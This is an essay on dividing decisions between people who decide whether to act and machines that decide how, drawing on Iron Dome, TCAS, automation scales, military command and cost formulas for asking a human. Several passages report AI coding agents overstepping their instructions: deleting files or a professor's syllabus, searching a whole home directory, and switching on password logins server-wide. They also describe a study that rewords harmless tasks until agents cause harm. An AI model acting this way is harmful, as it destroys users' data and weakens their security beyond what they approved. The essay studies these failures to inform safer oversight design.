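# Humans deciding whether to act and machines deciding how, under time pressure

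## What does it mean to separate whether to act from how to act?

In many automated systems, a person decides whether to act in a particular case and a machine works out how. Weapons and medical devices divide decisions this way and, more recently, so do AI agents that write software. Designers usually use this division when events move too fast, or involve too much calculation, for a person to do the whole job.

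Iron Dome, the Israeli system that shoots down short-range rockets, separates the two decisions fairly cleanly. According to Defense Update's trade-press article *Iron Dome Battle management Demonstrated*, the software plots the path of each incoming rocket and marks it red if it threatens a protected area. For each red rocket, it computes more than 800 possible interceptions within a few seconds to find the best match of interceptor, launcher and launch unit, subject to limits such as no-fire zones and the safety of friendly aircraft. It then displays the highest-ranked plan and waits for the operator's approval. If the operator approves, the missile launches immediately and steers itself toward the target. The operator can also choose another plan or name a particular launcher.

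The operator makes the go decision, which is whether to act at all in a particular case. The software works out the means, which covers the method, target, force, timing and sequence of steps. In Iron Dome, however, the target is already set when the operator decides, because the operator approves fire against a particular rocket. A person's approval covers much more when the machine also picks the target.

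### Advice and orders from a machine

Two other arrangements look similar. The machine may advise while the person decides everything, or the machine may decide while the person carries out the decision. Aviation has both, in two versions of the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft and warns of a possible collision. The simpler version, TCAS I, only points out traffic so that the pilot can look for it. The pilot decides whether to maneuver and which way.

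TCAS II, which US rules require on larger airliners, turns the Iron Dome split around. The machine determines that the aircraft must maneuver and in which direction, and the pilot flies the maneuver. The FAA, the US Federal Aviation Administration, explains the logic in an introductory booklet. The computer keeps estimating a quantity called tau, roughly the time left until the two aircraft are closest:

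tau (seconds) = 3600 × distance (nautical miles) ÷ closing speed (knots)

Two aircraft 6.25 nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots have a tau of 25 seconds. The computer makes a similar estimate of the time until they reach the same altitude. When both numbers fall below a threshold, which rises from 15 seconds at low altitude to 35 seconds at cruising height, TCAS II issues a resolution advisory, a spoken and displayed instruction such as "climb" or "descend". (Slow approaches need extra distance rules, because two aircraft drifting together can get very close without tau ever becoming small.)

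To choose the instruction, the computer projects the other aircraft's path and compares the vertical separation that a climb and a descent would give. It chooses a direction that avoids crossing the other aircraft's altitude, if that leaves enough room, and then normally picks the mildest maneuver that gives enough separation. If the other aircraft also carries TCAS II, the two units coordinate over a data link so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends. The pilot has to disconnect the autopilot, start the maneuver within five seconds and follow the advisory even if air traffic control instructs otherwise. Swiss pilots have the same duty, according to the Federal Office of Civil Aviation's *Resolution advisories* (2025).

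The pilot can still refuse in narrow circumstances. The FAA lets a crew decline the maneuver when it would endanger the flight, or when they have the other aircraft firmly in sight and can stay clear of it. A crew that declines takes over responsibility for separation.

Pilots are a weak point in this arrangement because they often do not follow the advisories. Drozdowski and Michalski, in *What's Going On Up There?*, used radar data covering nine million flight hours to check what crews did after an advisory. They classed only 38% of advisories as followed; in 58% of cases the crew did not respond or flew the opposite way. IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a reminder from the international federation of air traffic controllers, puts the share who flew the opposite way at 34%. Some crews were just slow to respond. Compliance was markedly better 12 seconds after the advisory, though crews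 were still flying almost a third of advisories incorrectly. Radar also cannot show whether a crew had the other aircraft in sight, so some of the non-responses may have been legitimate. Seeing the other aircraft would not justify flying the opposite way, however, because the FAA's guidance forbids maneuvering against an advisory.

A Tupolev Tu-154 airliner and a Boeing 757 freighter collided over Überlingen, Germany, on July 1, 2002, killing all 71 people on board the two aircraft, according to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*. TCAS had instructed the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend. The official investigation, as summarized in FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, found that air traffic control noticed the conflict too late, and that the Tupolev crew obeyed the controller's instruction to descend and kept descending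 after TCAS told them to climb. TCAS's two instructions formed a joint plan for how to avoid a collision. The 757's descent would help only if the Tupolev climbed, and neither the controller nor the Tupolev crew was working from that plan.

Airbus now offers a function that uses the autopilot and flight director to help crews follow advisories. On the A380 and A350, the aircraft can enter the climb or descent with no pilot action, so the machine executes the maneuver as well as choosing it. 50SkyShades' *Risks from in flight pilot error persist* attributes this design partly to concern that pilots would react too slowly or incorrectly.

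### Levels and stages of automation

The standard vocabulary for dividing work between people and machines comes from research on underwater robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people operate undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. Fully autonomous machines were out of reach for such work at the time, so they set out a range of options between manual control and full automation. Their original table ran to three pages. Most later authors use a condensed list of ten levels, which Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, reproduce before criticizing it:

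| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no assistance |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of alternatives |
| 3 | Narrows them down to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it decides to |
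| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person |

Iron Dome, as Defense Update describes it, is at level 5. TCAS II is nominally at level 4, because the computer suggests one maneuver and the pilot flies it, but no level on the scale covers a suggestion that the pilot must obey.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) addresses part of this problem by splitting the work into four stages: gathering information, analyzing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation. In TCAS II, for example, the first three stages are heavily automated and a human carries out the fourth.

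The third stage, selecting an action, combines whether to act with how to act. It means choosing from a list: do nothing, use plan 1, use plan 2, and so on. With 800 candidate interceptions, the list has 801 entries. Iron Dome's software reduces the 800 plans to one, and the operator then chooses between that plan and doing nothing. Both are selecting an action, so a single level of automation for the stage cannot show that the software decided how to act and the operator decided whether to act.

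The 1978 scheme separated the two decisions better than its descendants did. Johnson and colleagues note that it listed "select action" and "approve action" as separate functions, alongside requesting options, getting options, starting the action and telling the person about it. The computer could therefore select while the human approved. This distinction faded as the short list replaced the long table. Approval still differs slightly from a go decision, because approval comes after selection and applies to a finished plan, whereas a person can also give the go decision before any plan exists, for instance by telling a coding agent to fix a bug.

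Two of the other objections that Johnson and colleagues raise apply to any attempt to separate whether to act from how. One, about filtering, is that whoever gathers the options may hold more power than whoever picks among them, if the person picking has no other way to learn what the options were. In Iron Dome, a rocket that the software does not mark red never triggers a proposal, so the machine has in effect already decided not to act. If it has misjudged where that rocket will land, the operator has no proposal to approve.

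Their other objection is that almost any machine counts as fully autonomous if its task is defined narrowly enough. Sheridan and Verplank avoided this problem by using their table's title to limit it to "a single elemental decisive step". Later researchers applied the levels to whole systems, and Sheridan remarked that people had taken them more seriously than expected. A claim that a person decides whether to act likewise needs to specify the act. An Iron Dome operator approves a launch, but the interceptor sets off its own warhead near the target without separate approval. The detonation is a go decision if the act in question is firing the warhead, but part of the means if the act is intercepting the target.

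### Consent, veto and override

A person can control an action in several ways, which are easiest to tell apart by asking what happens if the person does nothing.

A machine that needs consent waits until a person says yes (level 5 on the ten-step scale), while a machine subject to a veto acts unless a person says no in time (level 6). An override is a person's power to stop or change an action that the machine has already begun. If the person does nothing, the action runs to its end. Defense Update uses "override" more loosely, for an operator who names a different launcher before anything has fired, when the operator is still giving or withholding consent.

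The ten-step scale has no level for override, and the older scheme handles override little better. Johnson and colleagues point out that at one level of the older scheme, the computer informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it", but the functions assigned to the human at that level do not include stopping it.

Much of the policy debate instead uses the terms "human in the loop" and "human on the loop". The loop is the cycle of observing a situation, making sense of it, deciding and acting. A person in the loop takes an active part in each decision, while a person on the loop supervises and steps in when necessary. The terms don't reliably correspond to consent and veto, though people often use them that way. Block, in *A Laws of War Review of Contemporary Land-Based Missile Defence System*, calls Iron Dome "human-in-the-loop" technology.

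*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of air defense systems, uses five levels of human control adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. A person is in the loop only when deliberating about specific targets or choosing from a list of them. A person who approves a target that the program has selected is on the loop, as is a person who has a short time to veto it. By that standard, the Iron Dome operator who accepts the software's proposal is on the loop, whereas Block labels the same system "in the loop". The terms "consent" and "veto" are more useful because they leave less room for such disagreement.

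Bode and Watts group approval with veto because, they argue, a formal requirement for approval can become a veto in practice when an air defense system runs at machine speed. The system still fires only if the operator approves, but an operator with a moment to answer cannot check much, and so approves by default and refuses only if something looks wrong. A system designed to require consent can therefore operate with something closer to a veto, and one has to look at the time available to know whether it does.

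### Why the person gets the yes or no

People usually justify the split by citing responsibility and values on the human side and speed and computation on the machine side. *When Should Machines Make Decisions?* (Conn, 2017) collects versions of both arguments from interviews for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. The philosopher Patrick Lin told Conn that without human control it could be unclear who is responsible when something goes wrong, though he added that how much control is necessary depends on the decision. If a person decided to act, that person can at least be asked about the decision.

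Deciding whether to act involves values because whether an action is worth its downsides depends on what people care about. An Iron Dome operator named Elisha told Israel Today that crews have to decide "in a flash" which rockets to shoot down, since interceptors used on stray rockets won't be available for those heading toward population centers. The software already does much of that sorting, but a rocket's trajectory is less help in deciding how many interceptors to save for later and how much risk to people on the ground to accept now.

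The case for letting the machine decide how to act is simpler. No operator could compare 800 interceptions in a few seconds. The AI researcher Roman Yampolskiy told Conn that people are generally too slow for events such as algorithmic trading and cannot keep thousands of variables in mind. The details also often matter little. The psychologist Joshua Greene gave the example of a robot that walks on legs. Nobody wants to decide where each foot lands, and the person in charge can leave that to the machine as long as its choices do not conflict with a higher-level command.

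Greene also saw that this separation stops working when a machine can act in open-ended ways. He asked, "how do you delegate anything without delegating everything?" Someone who tells an employee to solve a problem does not add that the employee should not murder anybody or spend all the company's money. Those limits are obvious to the employee but may not be to a machine. Iron Dome's designers could write the important limits into the software because there are only so many ways to fire an interceptor. When a machine can choose among many ways to act, that choice also involves values, so a person who decides only whether to act leaves some of the moral question to the machine.

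Speed also matters when deciding whether to act, because answering yes or no takes time. The important quantity is the time budget, which is the time between detecting a situation and the last moment when acting still helps. It varies enormously between systems, and the table below gives rough figures for typical designs of four of them. An automated external defibrillator is the device that bystanders use to shock a heart out of a deadly rhythm. A coding agent is an AI program that writes and runs code, and an approval step is a point where it stops for a person to accept, reject or edit what it proposes.

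| System | Who decides whether | Who decides how | Rough time budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic emergency braking | The car, though the driver can often override it | The car | A second or two |
| Missile defense (Iron Dome) | The operator, by consent | The software, unless the operator picks another plan | Seconds to a few minutes |
| Automated external defibrillator | The device permits or blocks a shock; on many models a bystander then presses the button | The device | A few minutes |
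| Coding agent with approval steps | The user | The agent, subject to the user's edits | Usually no fixed limit |

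## Can a person judge whether to act without knowing how it will be done?

A person often can't judge whether to act without knowing how it will be done, because whether an action is worth taking can depend on how someone carries it out. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), a university asks a lecturer to teach a summer course that would help students a great deal, but only if it is taught well. If the lecturer would in fact teach it badly, the students may be better off without it. The same difficulty arises when a person decides whether to act and a machine chooses how, because the person's approval of the goal may not extend to what the machine does.

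The philosopher Onora O'Neill (2001) argues in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information* that people always consent to some description of a proposal, and that their consent does not carry over to its consequences or its "more specific aspects". A patient may agree to an operation without agreeing to its likely after-effects. O'Neill also rejects the reply that the patient tacitly accepts the rest, because a patient who stays silent may not have noticed the problem, or may be too tired or frightened to object.

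Users of AI agents can also face a decision about whether to allow an action without knowing how it will be done. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. In one, the agent asked for permission to run "python3 setup.py". A user who approves this routine-looking request allows whatever code the script contains.

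O'Neill asks what makes it legitimate to do something to the person who consents. A go decision often affects other people, so it also matters whether the decision was correct. Correctness is a less demanding standard, because a person can be right to say yes without knowing the details, provided none of them would have changed the answer.

### The sign test

Take an AI agent that looks after a server whose disk is filling up. It could free space by clearing temporary files, compressing old logs or deleting a backup. Let v(m, s) be the value of using means m in situation s, compared with doing nothing:

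v(m, s) = value of the outcome with m in s − value of the outcome of doing nothing in s

Suppose an agent can free space by clearing temporary files (worth +10), compressing logs (+6) or deleting the backup (−20). When it asks "May I free some space?", the right answer is yes if it will use either of the first two methods, and no if it will delete the backup. A person who doesn't know which method it will choose can't tell which answer is right.

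A person can safely decide whether to act without knowing how when v has the same sign for all the means the machine may choose. If all the values are positive, yes is right whatever the machine picks, and if all are negative, no is right. The disk example fails this test until the person forbids deleting the backup, which leaves means worth +10 and +6. The machine may still pick the worse of the two, but the result would be worth only 4 less and yes would still be right.

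This is the reasoning behind an envelope, the set of means a machine may use without asking again. The person only has to rule out the means that would make it wrong to say yes, and doesn't have to choose among the rest. If nothing inside the envelope works, the machine has to ask again, and the person then decides separately whether to delete the backup.

An envelope that passes the test in one situation can fail it in another. If a colleague keeps the only copy of some results in the temporary folder, clearing that folder might be worth −15. The person who set the envelope would need to know about the results, or to have written a limit that covers them anyway, such as a ban on deleting the only copy of anything.

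The limits also need to cover effects, such as the loss of a backup, rather than specific commands, because many commands can have the same effect. Many coding agents run behind filters that check the text of each command. Zhong and colleagues point out that preventing deletion this way means blocking the standard delete command "rm", then "unlink", then Python's delete functions and countless other routes to the same result.

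### What the machine would do and what it could do

Sometimes nobody can rule out the bad means, and the person has to decide knowing that acting could turn out better or worse than not acting, depending on the means used. Philosophers have debated a similar problem in which one person makes both the initial decision and the later choices about carrying it out. In their standard case, Professor Procrastinate is asked to comment on a graduate student's paper before a job talk. If she agrees and does the work, the student gets a first-rate job offer. If she declines, the student asks someone else and gets a second-rate one. If she agrees but never does the work, the student gets no offer, and this is what would in fact happen if she agreed.

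Actualists hold that she should decline, because what matters is what she would do after agreeing. Possibilists hold that she should agree, because she could do the work and agreeing is part of the best course open to her.

The actualist answer is more convincing for a person deciding whether to let a machine act. Procrastinate can still write the comments, but a user who has said yes and walked away no longer controls what the agent picks. If the agent was always going to delete the backup, it matters little that it could have cleared the temporary files instead.

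Actualists usually assume that there is a fact about what someone would do. *Probabilism* (2023) challenges that assumption, and it is an awkward one for AI agents too, since the same instruction can lead an agent down different routes on different runs. Probabilities are more useful here. If the agent deletes the backup with probability p and otherwise clears the temporary files, the expected value of saying yes is

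10(1 − p) − 20p = 10 − 30p

which is positive only if p is below one third. If the agent would otherwise compress logs, p has to be below about 23%. So without an envelope the person needs to know something about how the machine chooses, which is the knowledge that the split was supposed to make unnecessary.

The Stanford Encyclopedia also describes a related test by the philosopher Erik Carlson, in which an act must be "invariably optimal", meaning best whatever else the person does. The sign test is much easier to pass, since it requires only that every permitted means be better than doing nothing.

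### Doing nothing is also a choice

The values above compare each means with doing nothing, which has consequences too. Declining is better than agreeing and failing because the student still gets a second-rate offer when Procrastinate declines. If nobody else could read the paper, declining would also leave the student with no offer, so Procrastinate would do no harm by agreeing.

Suppose the server's database will stop tonight unless the agent frees some space, and that the stoppage would be a loss of 25. Any of the three ways of freeing space would prevent it, so the value of each, compared with doing nothing, rises by 25.

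| Means | Value when nothing is urgent | Value when the database is about to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Clear temporary files | +10 | +35 |
| Compress old logs | +6 | +31 |
| Delete the backup | −20 | +5 |

All three values are now positive, so the person should say yes even without an envelope. But deleting the backup is still 30 worse than clearing the temporary files. In an emergency, almost anything can be better than doing nothing, so the sign test is easy to pass and not very informative. The person still has good reason to set an envelope, because a correct yes can lead to a needlessly bad outcome.

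Unlike refusing, waiting keeps the options open for a while and may give the person time to find out what is in the backup. But the disk keeps filling, and compressing logs may become impossible once there is no room to write the compressed copies. A person who leaves a request unanswered accepts whatever happens in the meantime, whether or not they mean to.

### Go decisions inside the means

An agent told to "free some disk space" has to make several smaller decisions, including whether to delete the backup. As with the detonation of Iron Dome's warhead, that decision is part of the means if the act in question is freeing space, and a go decision if the act is deleting the backup.

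Most steps in a task don't need separate approval. A step needs it when the step could be wrong even though the larger task is right, and the person's first decision didn't settle whether to take it. Clearing a cache rarely needs separate approval, but deleting a backup, emailing a customer or changing who can log in often does.

Agents regularly make mistakes in deciding how to carry out a task. In the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, one agent deleted files when asked to archive them, and another searched a user's entire home directory when asked to find a file in one project. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, the request to renumber pages was reasonable, but the agent also destroyed a year of lecture notes.

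Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, searched for such failures. They took ordinary computer tasks and had a language model reword the instructions slightly, keeping them harmless and realistic. An agent then attempted the task. If the agent did nothing harmful, the model revised the wording and tried again, up to ten times. In one example, the user wanted to set up an account with restricted access on a server, and the agent switched on password logins for the whole machine, which weakened the security of every account. The user did not know that the task involved deciding whether to change the login rules for everybody.

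The search succeeded for up to 72.5% of its starting points in operating-system tasks with Claude 4.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, since superseded. Because the procedure kept rewording instructions until something went wrong, this rate doesn't measure how often agents cause harm in everyday use. But it suggests that harmless-sounding requests containing a dangerous decision are not hard to find. Agents repeatedly responded to vague cleanup requests by deleting far more than the user wanted.

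Inner decisions can also come before approval. Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University argue in Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control* (2026) that a final human yes or no to a strike comes too late. By then, algorithms may have positioned forces and ranked targets, narrowing what the person can sensibly choose. These earlier steps can affect the sign test by changing the value of doing nothing. If the software has moved units to where they are exposed unless the strike goes ahead, refusing is more dangerous than it was before the move.

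Annett and Giordano would build the commander's priorities into the software rather than have a person approve every intermediate step, which would give up the speed that makes the software attractive. The priorities would take the form of constraints and of weights, which make some kinds of behavior more likely and others less. A hard constraint can remove a harmful means from the envelope, but a weight only lowers the chance that the machine picks it, so the person still has to estimate p. The proposal is still a concept, and their article reports no trial of it.

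### The case from military command

Armies have long separated purpose from method, and many consider this the better way to command. The German tradition is called *Auftragstaktik*, roughly "mission-type tactics". The *Auftrag* is the purpose and objective, which the Australian Army Research Centre frames as the question "What should one do?" The subordinate commander decides how to carry it out.

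The U.S. Army's *ADP 6-0* (2019), a doctrine manual, traces the practice of letting subordinates choose their methods back to the Prussian reforms that followed Napoleon's victory at Jena. The reformers saw that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did, and could respond faster if free to act on what they saw. A superior would set a clear goal, provide the resources and fix a time frame, and the subordinate would plan the rest. German regulations adopted the approach in 1888. A U.S. Army regulation of 1905 gave similar advice, partly for reasons of time. If the situation might change before an order arrived, the order should avoid detailed instructions and "leave open the means to be employed".

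This is good evidence that someone can direct an action without choosing the means, even when the stakes are high and time is short. But commanders give their subordinates more than approval to act. The Army's definition of commander's intent, quoted in From the Green Notebook's *The Science and Art of Command* (2022), covers the operation's purpose and the result the commander wants. Subordinates can then act "without further orders, even when the operation does not unfold as planned".

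Knowing the purpose helps a subordinate judge the means. If a user tells an agent to "free some disk space", deleting a backup is one option among several. If the user instead says "free some disk space so that tonight's backup has room, because we may need to restore last week's data", they have approved the action and also told the agent something about v. An agent that understands the sentence can work out that last week's backup has to stay.

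Whether the agent will use that information is less certain, and the comparison with soldiers is weaker here. Subordinate officers share years of training with their commander and much unspoken knowledge about what an army may and may not do. *ADP 6-0* treats this as a condition of the method, which requires competent subordinates, mutual trust and shared understanding. Officers can also query an order that makes no sense, and they have a duty to refuse one that is clearly unlawful. A commander who leaves the means open relies on all of this to rule out the terrible options.

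Iron Dome's software has no such background and cannot object to a launch on moral grounds. Today's AI agents are an intermediate case, because they know a lot about the world and can ask questions or decline. But Jones and colleagues found that the agents did not reliably take basic precautions, such as preserving data or keeping a change as narrow as possible, when the instruction left them implicit. Agents can also lose track of explicit limits, whereas a lieutenant may misjudge an order but is unlikely to forget it the same day. In 28 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, the user's instructions had dropped out of the agent's working context after the software condensed a long session.

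Under Auftragstaktik, officers were also expected to depart from earlier instructions if the situation required it. Most people would not want a machine to have that freedom, since limits give little protection if the machine may exceed them on its own judgment.

Human armies also find it hard to keep up mission command, in which subordinates decide how to carry out a commander's orders. General Stephen Townsend, then head of the US Army's training and doctrine command, said that many soldiers found the idea "confusing or insincere", according to the U.S. Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command*. One reason, according to Air University's research guide *Mission Command*, is that senior commanders who can watch a battle through live data feel compelled to step in when a subordinate does something slightly unexpected, which erodes trust on both sides.

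### Are whether and how separate decisions in people?

Neuroscience offers some support for the idea that people themselves make these decisions separately. Marcel Brass and Patrick Haggard proposed in 2008 that an intentional action has three partly independent components: what to do, when to do it and whether to do it at all. (The "means" of a machine's action, as used here, covers both what and when.)

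*The What, the When, and the Whether of Intentional Action* (Zapparoli, Seghezzi and Paulesu, 2017) tested the model by pooling 15 brain-imaging studies that compared freely chosen actions with cued ones, and grouping the reported peaks of brain activity by location. Along the inner surface of the frontal lobes, decisions about whether to act tended to involve areas further forward than decisions about what to do and when. The three kinds of decision also differed in the areas they involved deeper in the brain and elsewhere in the cortex.

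Only four of the studies examined the decision whether to act, and the researchers describe the literature as barely sufficient for statistical inference. A larger database of experiments showed a similar separation, but mostly in tasks where people were responding to cues, so the brain regions involved are not specific to free choice. *Detecting traces of consciousness in the process of intending to act* interprets the three components as phases of a single process, which would make them less independent than the original model implies.

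Even a clean separation in the brain would not answer the objection, because the right answer to one decision can depend on the answer to another that involves different brain areas. In these experiments, people often chose something like when to extend a finger, and nothing important depends on that choice, so the sign test barely applies. We also can't learn how to build a machine from these findings. Designers choose where a program divides its decisions, and Iron Dome's division would work equally well if the human brain handled what, when and whether all in one place.

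### Proportionality in the law of war

Whether to launch a military strike is hard to separate from how to carry it out, because the strike's legality can depend on the means used. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.

Suppose a commander wants to destroy an enemy headquarters on a street that is crowded by day. The commander might expect dozens of civilian deaths from a large bomb at noon, and perhaps none from a small guided missile at three in the morning. Whether to destroy the headquarters therefore has no single lawful answer until somebody chooses the weapon and the time. The time can also change the military advantage, because a missile fired at night will hit an almost empty building if the enemy staff sleep somewhere else.

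It helps to set an envelope, meaning limits on how the strike is carried out. The commander could cap the size of the warhead, allow a window of a few hours and require that the street be clear. But people move, so a strike that was acceptable when the commander approved it may not be when the weapon arrives. Either the approval has to expire quickly or something has to keep checking that the street is clear.

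A harder problem is that there are no agreed units for comparing civilian deaths with military advantage, so deciding whether v is positive or negative is itself a moral judgment. If software works out which weapons and times count as proportionate and the commander then approves "the strike", the software has made part of the decision whether to act. A proportionate weapon can also be the wrong choice if another would achieve the same result with less harm to civilians, and the law separately requires attackers to take feasible precautions when choosing their means of attack. Deleting the backup in the emergency was wrong for a similar reason, because it was better than doing nothing but much worse than another available option.

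### Is it enough to know the worst permitted means?

Defenders of the split have a good reply to much of this, which is that the person doesn't need to know which method the machine will choose, only the worst one it is allowed to choose. If even that is better than doing nothing, so is every other permitted method. An Iron Dome operator would then make one comparison instead of weighing 800 plans.

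A person can safely approve an action without knowing how it will be done if even the worst permitted means would be acceptable. To refuse safely, they would need to know that even the best permitted means would do harm. The test for approval works well for a machine as limited as Iron Dome, but is much harder to apply to an agent with access to a whole computer. Jones and colleagues argue that an instruction guaranteed to match what the user wants would have to list every relevant constraint and expectation, which is infeasible and would defeat the point of giving instructions in ordinary language. Someone who approves a request to free disk space is probably picturing the typical way of doing it, and may never think of the worst.

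The worst way to carry out an action may also be a combination of steps that each look fine. Suppose a file has two backup copies. Deleting either copy is harmless while the other exists, so a person who considered each deletion separately would approve both, but an agent that carried out both would leave the file with no backup. The person therefore has to look for the worst permitted plan, and the number of possible plans grows very quickly with the number of steps.

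Taken strictly, the rule would also forbid too much, because almost any capable agent could do something dreadful within its permissions. Surgeons and taxi drivers could too, but people still hire them because they are unlikely to. That is a reasonable way to decide, though it relies on a probability rather than on the worst case. For a machine, estimating that probability takes some knowledge of how it behaves.

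Designers can make the worst case less bad instead. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a provisional state until the user reviews and accepts them. If being able to undo the deletion of a backup reduces the loss from 20 to 1, the agent in the earlier example would have to choose deletion more than 90% of the time before saying yes became a mistake. The user can then start the task knowing little about how the agent will do it, and decide what to keep after seeing what it did. A file system can't take back a password the agent has sent to a stranger, so actions like that still need a firm limit or separate approval beforehand.

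## When does waiting for a human cost more than it gains?

Waiting for a person's answer is worse than acting without one when the harm done during the wait, plus the harm from the person's mistakes, exceeds the harm from the false alarms the person would have stopped. This depends on how long people take to answer and how quickly a late response loses its value. It also depends on how rushed people are, because they judge less well when they hurry.

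### Where the time goes

A person who has to approve an action must notice the request, understand the situation, decide and respond. The machine can afford to wait only if

noticing + understanding + deciding + responding ≤ time budget

Suppose the server's disk from the earlier example will be full in ten minutes and the agent needs one minute to clear files, so the time budget is nine minutes. The user takes seven minutes to see the agent's message, two minutes to check the proposal, half a minute to decide and five seconds to click, so the approval arrives 35 seconds too late.

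Most of that time passed before the user noticed the request, so an alert on their phone would help far more than a simpler approval button. It would also not impair the user's judgment, whereas giving them less time to understand the request can make their answer worse. In *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, participants answered clinical questions with the help of a medical literature search. Those under high time pressure got 41.0% right, compared with 64.7% for those under low pressure. Before the search, without a time limit, the same groups had scored 30.7% and 36.1%, so most of the gap arose during the search.

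### Hard deadlines and gradual losses

An answer keeps its full value until a hard deadline and is worthless afterwards. When the loss is gradual instead, every further delay makes the outcome somewhat worse. In a cardiac arrest, for example, the chance of survival falls with each minute.

In *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) simulated an inspection line with a hard deadline. Each part reached a diverter 400 milliseconds after a camera captured it, and it passed as good unless a decision had arrived by then. They compared a program that judged every part perfectly with a small learned model that made mistakes, and they added delays to both. The simulation involved no people, but a part would also pass as good if a human's decision arrived late.

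With no added delay, the learned model cost 0.84 more per part than the perfect program and let 11.2% of defective parts through. The perfect program's cost stayed at 0.03 per part for delays of up to 380 milliseconds. At delays of 400 milliseconds or more, every decision came too late, so every part passed and both programs cost 7.52 per part.

Once the deadline passes, the harm from waiting depends on what the system does by default. If the line had rejected parts by default, late decisions would have wasted good parts instead of letting bad ones through. Anyone who designs a system with a hard deadline also chooses what happens when nobody answers in time.

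When response times vary, many answers can miss the deadline even if the average answer meets it. When Shin and colleagues let the perfect program's delay vary by up to 50 milliseconds around 360, it missed the deadline for 30.4% of parts. Its cost per part was then 2.06, higher than the error-prone model's 1.83 at the same nominal delay. The learned model typically replied in 3.7 milliseconds, but when the computer ran four simulations at once, the slowest 1% of replies took at least 66.7 milliseconds. People's response times vary far more than this, so a designer should compare the time budget with a slow answer rather than an average one.

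The same researchers also measured a gradual loss from waiting in a shooting game, where a player's previous action continues until a new decision arrives. On one computer, a scripted player hit 94.3% of its shots when it could act at once and 87.9% when it had to wait for a reply from the learned model's server before each move. The learned model hit 81.6% with similar waits. Good decisions were still useful in this game when they came late, unlike on the inspection line.

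### Comparing the costs of acting, asking and doing nothing

Suppose a machine detects what may be a threat. It can act at once, ask a person first, or do nothing. The comparison needs six quantities:

- p is the chance that the threat is real.
- L is the loss if the threat is real and nobody acts.
- F is the cost of acting on a false alarm.
- D is the loss from the delay when the threat is real and the person approves.
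- h is the chance that the person approves action against a real threat.
- r is the chance that the person rejects a false alarm.

Assume that prompt action prevents the whole loss. Acting at once then costs something only when the alarm is false, and never acting costs something only when the threat is real:

cost of acting at once = (1 − p)F

cost of never acting = pL

Asking has more possible outcomes, because the person can be right or wrong in either case. If the threat is real, the person either approves, and the delay costs D, or wrongly refuses, and the full loss L follows. If the alarm is false, the person does no harm by refusing but incurs F by approving. Weighting each outcome by its probability gives

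cost of asking = p[hD + (1 − h)L] + (1 − p)(1 − r)F

Asking is therefore better than acting at once when

(1 − p)rF > p[hD + (1 − h)L]

The left side is the harm avoided when the person stops false alarms. The right side is the harm that asking the person causes when the threat is real, through delay and wrong refusals.

In this example, the threat has an even chance of being real (p = 0.5), the loss if nobody acts is 100, and the person approves 95% of real cases and rejects 90% of false ones. The table gives the expected loss from each choice for different values of F and D, with the lowest in bold.

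| Cost of a false alarm (F) | Loss from delay (D) | Act at once | Ask first | Never act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 | 20 | **6.9** | 50 |
| 40 | 40 | **20** | 23.5 | 50 |
| 40 | 100 | **20** | 52 | 50 |
| 150 | 40 | 75 | **29** | 50 |
| 150 | 100 | 75 | 57.5 | **50** |

With F at 40, asking is the best choice as long as D, the loss from delay, is less than about 33. Under a hard deadline, D is L multiplied by the chance that an approval comes too late. With L at 100, asking is therefore better than acting at once as long as fewer than about a third of approvals miss the deadline. So a slow person can still be worth asking if acting on a false alarm does enough harm.

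If a false alarm does little harm, even a short wait is hard to justify. When the user can easily undo the machine's action, F might be only 5. Acting at once would then mean a loss of 2.5, compared with 5.1 for asking, even with the small delay of 5.

Asking a person is also more useful when the machine's detector is often wrong. With F at 40 and 90% of alarms real, acting at once has an expected loss of 4. Asking has an expected loss of 4.9 even if the person answers instantly, because their occasional wrong refusals do more harm than they prevent by stopping the few false alarms. If only 10% of alarms are real and F is still 40, the expected loss is 7.9 for asking with a delay loss of 40, 10 for never acting, and 36 for acting at once.

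These numbers are invented, and real values of L and F can be hard to put in the same units, as with civilian deaths and military advantage. The formula also leaves out the person's time and the disruption to their other work. It is still useful for identifying which estimate a decision depends on. For example, two people may agree about the delay but disagree about whether a machine should wait because they disagree about how bad a false alarm would be.

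### When the delay removes all the benefit

If the answer always comes too late to help, D equals L, and the cost of asking becomes

pL + (1 − p)(1 − r)F

Once the person can no longer prevent any of the loss, asking costs at least pL, the cost of never acting. It can cost more because the person may still approve action on a false alarm. In the last row of the table, this raises the cost of asking from 50 to 57.5.

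The only sensible options left are automatic action and no action. Automatic action is better when (1 − p)F is less than pL, which in this example means that F, the harm from a false alarm, is below 100. The machine should therefore act on its own if F is 40 but not if it is 150. A designer who is uncomfortable with not acting at 150 can look for a less harmful way to act, a better detector or an earlier warning, but adding an approval that arrives too late will not help.

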